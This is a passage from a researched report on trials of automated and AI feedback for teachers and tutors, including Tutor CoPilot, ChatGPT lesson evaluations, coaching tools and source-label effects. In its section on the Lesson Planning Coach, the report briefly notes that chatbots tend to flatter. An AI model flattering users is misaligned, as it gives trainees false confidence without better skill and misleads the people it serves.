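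Tutors with feedback invited learners' ideas 8% more often and built on them 9% more often, and their learners voiced reasoning 15% more often. This makes it more likely that the Utah teachers' questions also affected reasoning, but that the smaller Utah trial couldn't detect it. Tutors in the comparison group did 91.5% of the talking, and feedback didn't change that share. Practice test results didn't change reliably either. In interviews, tutors often said they had tried to draw learners in, but the learners stayed silent.

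Of the 17 tutors interviewed, 14 remembered acting on the statistics, usually by trying to talk less, and 11 remembered acting on the suggestions. But 13 had never acted on the moments from their own transcripts, which several found redundant with the suggestions. Three tutors independently said they had stopped asking whether there were any questions and started asking what questions learners had. The researchers had written this change into their instructions to GPT-4 Turbo. It is good advice, and a teenage volunteer probably loses nothing by taking it. But the researchers had done the interpreting, and the tutors could adopt the advice without looking at what had happened in their own sessions.

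### Letting teachers choose the topic

If teachers ignore feedback because someone else chose the topic, letting them choose might help. *Does Increased Choice over Learning Topic Improve the Effectiveness of Automated Feedback* (2025) reports a trial of this with 583 volunteers who taught an online programming course in spring 2023. All received automated feedback, but only half could choose which of three teaching moves it covered and in which weeks. The researchers gave the rest the same mix of topics at random, so the two groups differed only in whether they had a choice.

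Having a choice made no detectable difference to whether instructors looked at their feedback, what they thought of it or how they taught. Students whose instructors had a choice attended slightly more sessions, about 3.7 on average instead of 3.6. The researchers hadn't expected this, and it could be due to chance, since they tested several outcomes and nothing they measured in the teaching explains it.

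The trial gave instructors only a limited choice. They picked a topic from a short list before the course began, when they had no transcripts to show what needed work. Choosing a topic after seeing their own lesson would require more judgement and might have a different effect.

### Coaches who use the numbers

A coach can make sure that somebody looks at the evidence. In *Facilitating Evidence-Based Instructional Coaching With Automated Feedback on Teacher Discourse*, Malamut, Demszky and colleagues (2025) followed nine mathematics coaches who tried the feedback tool M-Powering Teachers during the 2023–24 school year. They recorded 41 conversations between the coaches and 16 teachers. Sixteen of the conversations took place before the pair had used the tool. In the other 25, about 40% of the coaches' contributions referred to the tool's numbers, diagrams or transcript.

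The coaches mostly used the tool's output as evidence when they made observations, gave their own interpretations or asked teachers for theirs. One suggested comparing the questions that had led students to reason with those that hadn't, to see what each group had in common. When the tool had labelled a line wrongly, or seemed to have, others asked the teacher whether the label felt right or what the tool had missed. To answer, the teacher has to decide what counts as a focusing question, which they could have skipped if the label had been correct.

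This study is the clearest example in this research of automated feedback leading to the kind of thinking its designers hope for, though much of that was due to the coaches. They were experienced, had well-defined coaching routines and were trained to use the tool. The researchers also paid people to transcribe the lessons, so most schools would get worse transcripts. Even with these transcripts, nearly all the coaches complained that the tool missed student talk, especially in small groups. The study didn't measure whether anyone's teaching improved.

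One coach noticed that a teacher had set a goal for how many words students say at a stretch, which the teacher probably wouldn't have chosen if the tool couldn't measure it. That may be a good goal, but a classifier can't count everything that matters. For example, the fractions teacher could double the number of focusing questions without ever asking one about different denominators.

In *AI-enhanced coaching*, Hill, Malamut and colleagues report that over half the coaches in the pilot said the tool saved them time. Two coaches found that it saved less than they had expected, because somebody still has to reflect on what it records. Reflection is the purpose of coaching, so it is good that the tool doesn't remove that work.

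### ChatGPT as the coach

A teacher without a coach can paste a lesson transcript into a chatbot and ask it to evaluate the lesson. Heather Hill, who studies mathematics teaching at Harvard, tried this with ChatGPT 5.1, using transcripts of three lessons that two experts had rated as low, medium and high in quality. She asked for an overall assessment, strengths and weaknesses, and suggestions.

ChatGPT's feedback was closest to the experts' on the weak lesson. The teacher had wanted students to make pie charts but had set a task about how many pizzas a class of 17 would need, and ChatGPT's feedback identified the mismatch. Its feedback also matched most of the experts' view of the medium lesson, including that the explanation of how to turn percentages into decimals needed work. But it advised telling students to move the decimal point two places left, whereas Hill's team would have explained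 why a percentage and a decimal can express the same part of a whole.

ChatGPT did worst on the strong lesson, in which students had to decide which kind of graph suited several small data sets. It wrote that the lesson "drifted" at times, apparently because of conversations between students that the experts considered mathematically rich. It criticised the teacher for accepting different correct answers to the same question. It also recommended "concise, step-by-step directions", which would have left students with less to think about.

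A teacher who deferred to ChatGPT would therefore have improved the weak lesson and damaged the strong one. The advice for all three lessons favours clarity and order, which help a confused lesson, but too much of them can weaken a demanding one. In the fractions class, a teacher might let pupils argue for ten minutes about whether 1/3 or 1/5 is larger. This would look aimless on paper, and teaching a rule about comparing the bottom numbers would make the lesson more orderly. The children would then get the next question right without having to think about the size of the pieces.

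Teachers who give strong lessons are probably the best equipped to reject such advice. But good teachers also doubt themselves, and they couldn't tell from ChatGPT's reply that its feedback is less reliable for strong lessons. A useful check is to ask what pupils would no longer have to work out if the teacher followed a suggestion.

Three lessons are too few to establish a pattern. ChatGPT can also give quite different answers about the same transcript, and newer models may do better. A better prompt helped somewhat. When Hill accepted ChatGPT's offer to use her team's rating scheme, its advice on the strong lesson came closer to the experts', but ChatGPT rated the lesson too harshly and still treated multiple correct methods as confusing. Hill and colleagues add that ChatGPT typically made five or six suggestions per lesson, more than most teachers can act on at once.

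### Who the feedback seems to come from

Teachers might also judge feedback by its source. In *AI, Expert or Peer?*, Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025) gave each of 273 trainee teachers in Germany one unlabelled comment on a badly written learning goal about right-angled triangles. The comment came from an expert, another trainee or ChatGPT-4, and the trainees had to guess which. They did only a little better than the 33% expected by chance, recognising 46% of peers' comments, 40% of experts' and 36% of ChatGPT's.

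Trainees who got a ChatGPT comment rated it as more useful if they believed a person had written it. By itself this doesn't prove prejudice, because trainees who disliked a comment may have concluded that it came from a machine. But the label alone does seem to affect what people think of feedback. Jacobsen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Mertens and colleagues that attached labels at random to AI-written feedback. Teachers found the feedback less credible, useful and fair when it was labelled as AI, and 73% preferred the version labelled as a teacher's.

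Trainee teachers rewrote a learning goal after receiving feedback from ChatGPT, experts or peers. They adopted 52% of ChatGPT's suggestions, 45% of the experts' and 42% of the peers'. Only the quality of the comment clearly predicted how many of its suggestions they adopted. This is encouraging, but they had been told to implement the feedback and not their own ideas, so the study measured how well they could follow advice. It did not test whether they would have chosen to accept the advice or spotted bad advice, which matters more for over-reliance.

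### Feedback on a trainee's own plan

*From Time-Saving to Skill-Building* (Vernholz, Sims and Treagust, 2026) describes the Lesson Planning Coach, which reverses the usual roles in planning with AI. Trainee teachers in Western Australia write the lesson plan, and the tool comments on it. It checks whether the lesson's goals, content, methods, materials and timing fit together, suit what pupils already know, and match the state's curriculum. Trainees need this feedback because one university unit can have 80 to 160 of them, many on placements far from their tutors.

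Checking whether the parts of the lesson plan fit together could reveal the problem with the fractions quiz. If the goal is for pupils to compare fractions and explain their answers, five questions that use matching denominators and don't ask for explanations don't test it. The trainee would still have to think of better questions.

The tool also aims to build trainees' confidence in their ability to plan lessons through encouragement, examples and reassurance. This could help trainees who get discouraged, but chatbots already tend to flatter, and trainees could gain confidence without getting better at planning. The tool can't stop a trainee from submitting a plan that another chatbot wrote. The paper describes the tool's design but reports no evidence yet on whether it works.

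### Suggestions in the middle of a session

Tutor CoPilot offers tutors help while they are still talking to a student, whereas feedback after a lesson comes too late for the student who was confused. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (*Tutor CoPilot*, 2025) tested it in spring 2024 with a company that taught mathematics by text chat to American children in grades 3 to 6 (roughly ages 8 to 12). When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button. The software then removes names from recent messages, sends them to a language model and shows three possible replies. The tutor can edit one, ask for another or choose a different strategy, such as a hint or a simpler question. The researchers had built these strategies from recordings of experienced teachers thinking aloud.

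The researchers randomly assigned half of 900 tutors to have the tool. The analysis covers the 783 who went on to teach students in the study, which is why both numbers appear in accounts of the trial. The researchers measured whether students passed an exit ticket, a short test on the topic taken during the session.

| Students taught by | Passed without Tutor CoPilot | Passed with it |
|---|---|---|
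| All tutors | 62% | 66% |
| Less experienced tutors | 61% | 68% |
| Lower-rated tutors | 56% | 65% |

These figures compare all tutors who had the tool, including those who didn't use it, with tutors who didn't have it. Wang and colleagues estimate that the gain was 14 points in sessions where tutors used the tool. The two estimates imply that tutors used it in about three sessions in ten (4/14). Tutors with the tool asked students to explain their thinking roughly 10% more often and gave less empty praise such as "That's a good try!"

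The gain at the end of a session may not last. The trial found no significant improvement in end-of-year mathematics scores, but it wasn't designed to detect one, because students switched between tutors with and without the tool. The researchers roughly estimate that a full year with the tool might add 0.024 SD, which is tiny, but the software cost only about $20 per tutor per year.

### Why weaker educators' students gained here and lost in Turkey

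Students of lower-rated tutors gained most from Tutor CoPilot, whereas students of lower-performing teachers in the Turkish school trial did worse once their teachers had AI. The two tools gave educators very different kinds of help.

| | Tutor CoPilot | The Turkish teaching assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the educator typically got | A reply to one student's mistake | Lecture notes, homework, tests |
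| What the AI had to go on | The recent conversation with that student | Curriculum materials and what the teacher typed |
| Who counted as weaker | Tutors with low ratings from observed sessions | Teachers whose classes scored low for their department |
| How researchers measured learning | A short test in the session | Standardised exams |
| Weaker educators' students | +9 percentage points | −0.129 SD |

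The most important difference is probably what the AI replaced. Without help, this company's tutors often sent stock messages such as "Incorrect" and "Please try again", which are easy to improve on. The Turkish teachers used AI in place of their own lesson material, and even a weaker teacher's material may have suited the class better than a generic handout.

The tutoring task is also much narrower. If a child types that 1/5 is larger than 1/3, the mistake is on the screen, and a model needs little other information to suggest asking the child to draw both fractions. The child replies within a minute, so the tutor soon sees whether the suggestion worked. Someone who asks for a month's notes on fractions has to foresee the mistakes, and may not find out until the exam that the notes didn't cover one of them. Tutor CoPilot's designers had also decided in advance what good help looks like,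 whereas the Turkish teachers chose what to ask for.

Tutors and teachers also do different jobs. A tutor in a text chat may never meet the student again, so the tutor has little personal style to lose. A teacher has to hold a class's interest for months, and Sungu suspects that AI-written material made lessons duller. Tutor CoPilot had no detectable effect on how students rated their tutors or sessions.

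Some of the contrast may come from the measurements, since a test minutes after the help and an exam weeks later can produce different results for the same teaching. The Turkish classes labelled as having weaker teachers may partly have been classes of weaker students. In the American trial, lower-rated tutors' students had more room to improve, and the published comparison tests the effect within each group of tutors but not whether the effect differs between groups. These results are not enough to conclude that AI helps weak tutors and harms weak teachers. A better test would give the same teachers finished materials in one term and short suggestions about particular mistakes in another.

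### When the suggestions stop

The Tutor CoPilot results show what tutors achieved with the software, but not whether the tutors learnt anything. A tutor who has seen fifty good replies to confused students may start writing them unaided, or may only learn when to ask the tool for one. Wang and colleagues leave this question to future research. The tutoring company can no longer help answer it, because it introduced the tool in all its sessions after the trial and was no longer active by January 2025, according to J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*.

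Tutors can come to expect help from AI. In a British trial of LearnLM, an AI model for teaching, tutors supervised the AI's draft messages to students and approved the vast majority. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) quotes one tutor who "got to the point of being disappointed" in sessions without suggestions. The tutor's disappointment may have nothing to do with lost skill, because most of the tutors thought the tool's main benefit was helping them support several students at once.

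The Schoolhouse trial offers weak evidence that habits can outlast feedback. Of the 174 tutors in the comparison group for its second course, 51 had received feedback during an earlier one. When Demszky and colleagues excluded everyone with earlier feedback, the estimated effect on inviting learners' ideas rose from 1.1 to 2.0 extra invitations an hour. The estimate would rise like this if tutors whose feedback had stopped were still inviting more ideas than they used to, but the estimates are so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance. They also concern advice that tutors read after one session and had to remember in the next, whereas Tutor CoPilot's users could send a suggested reply without remembering anything.
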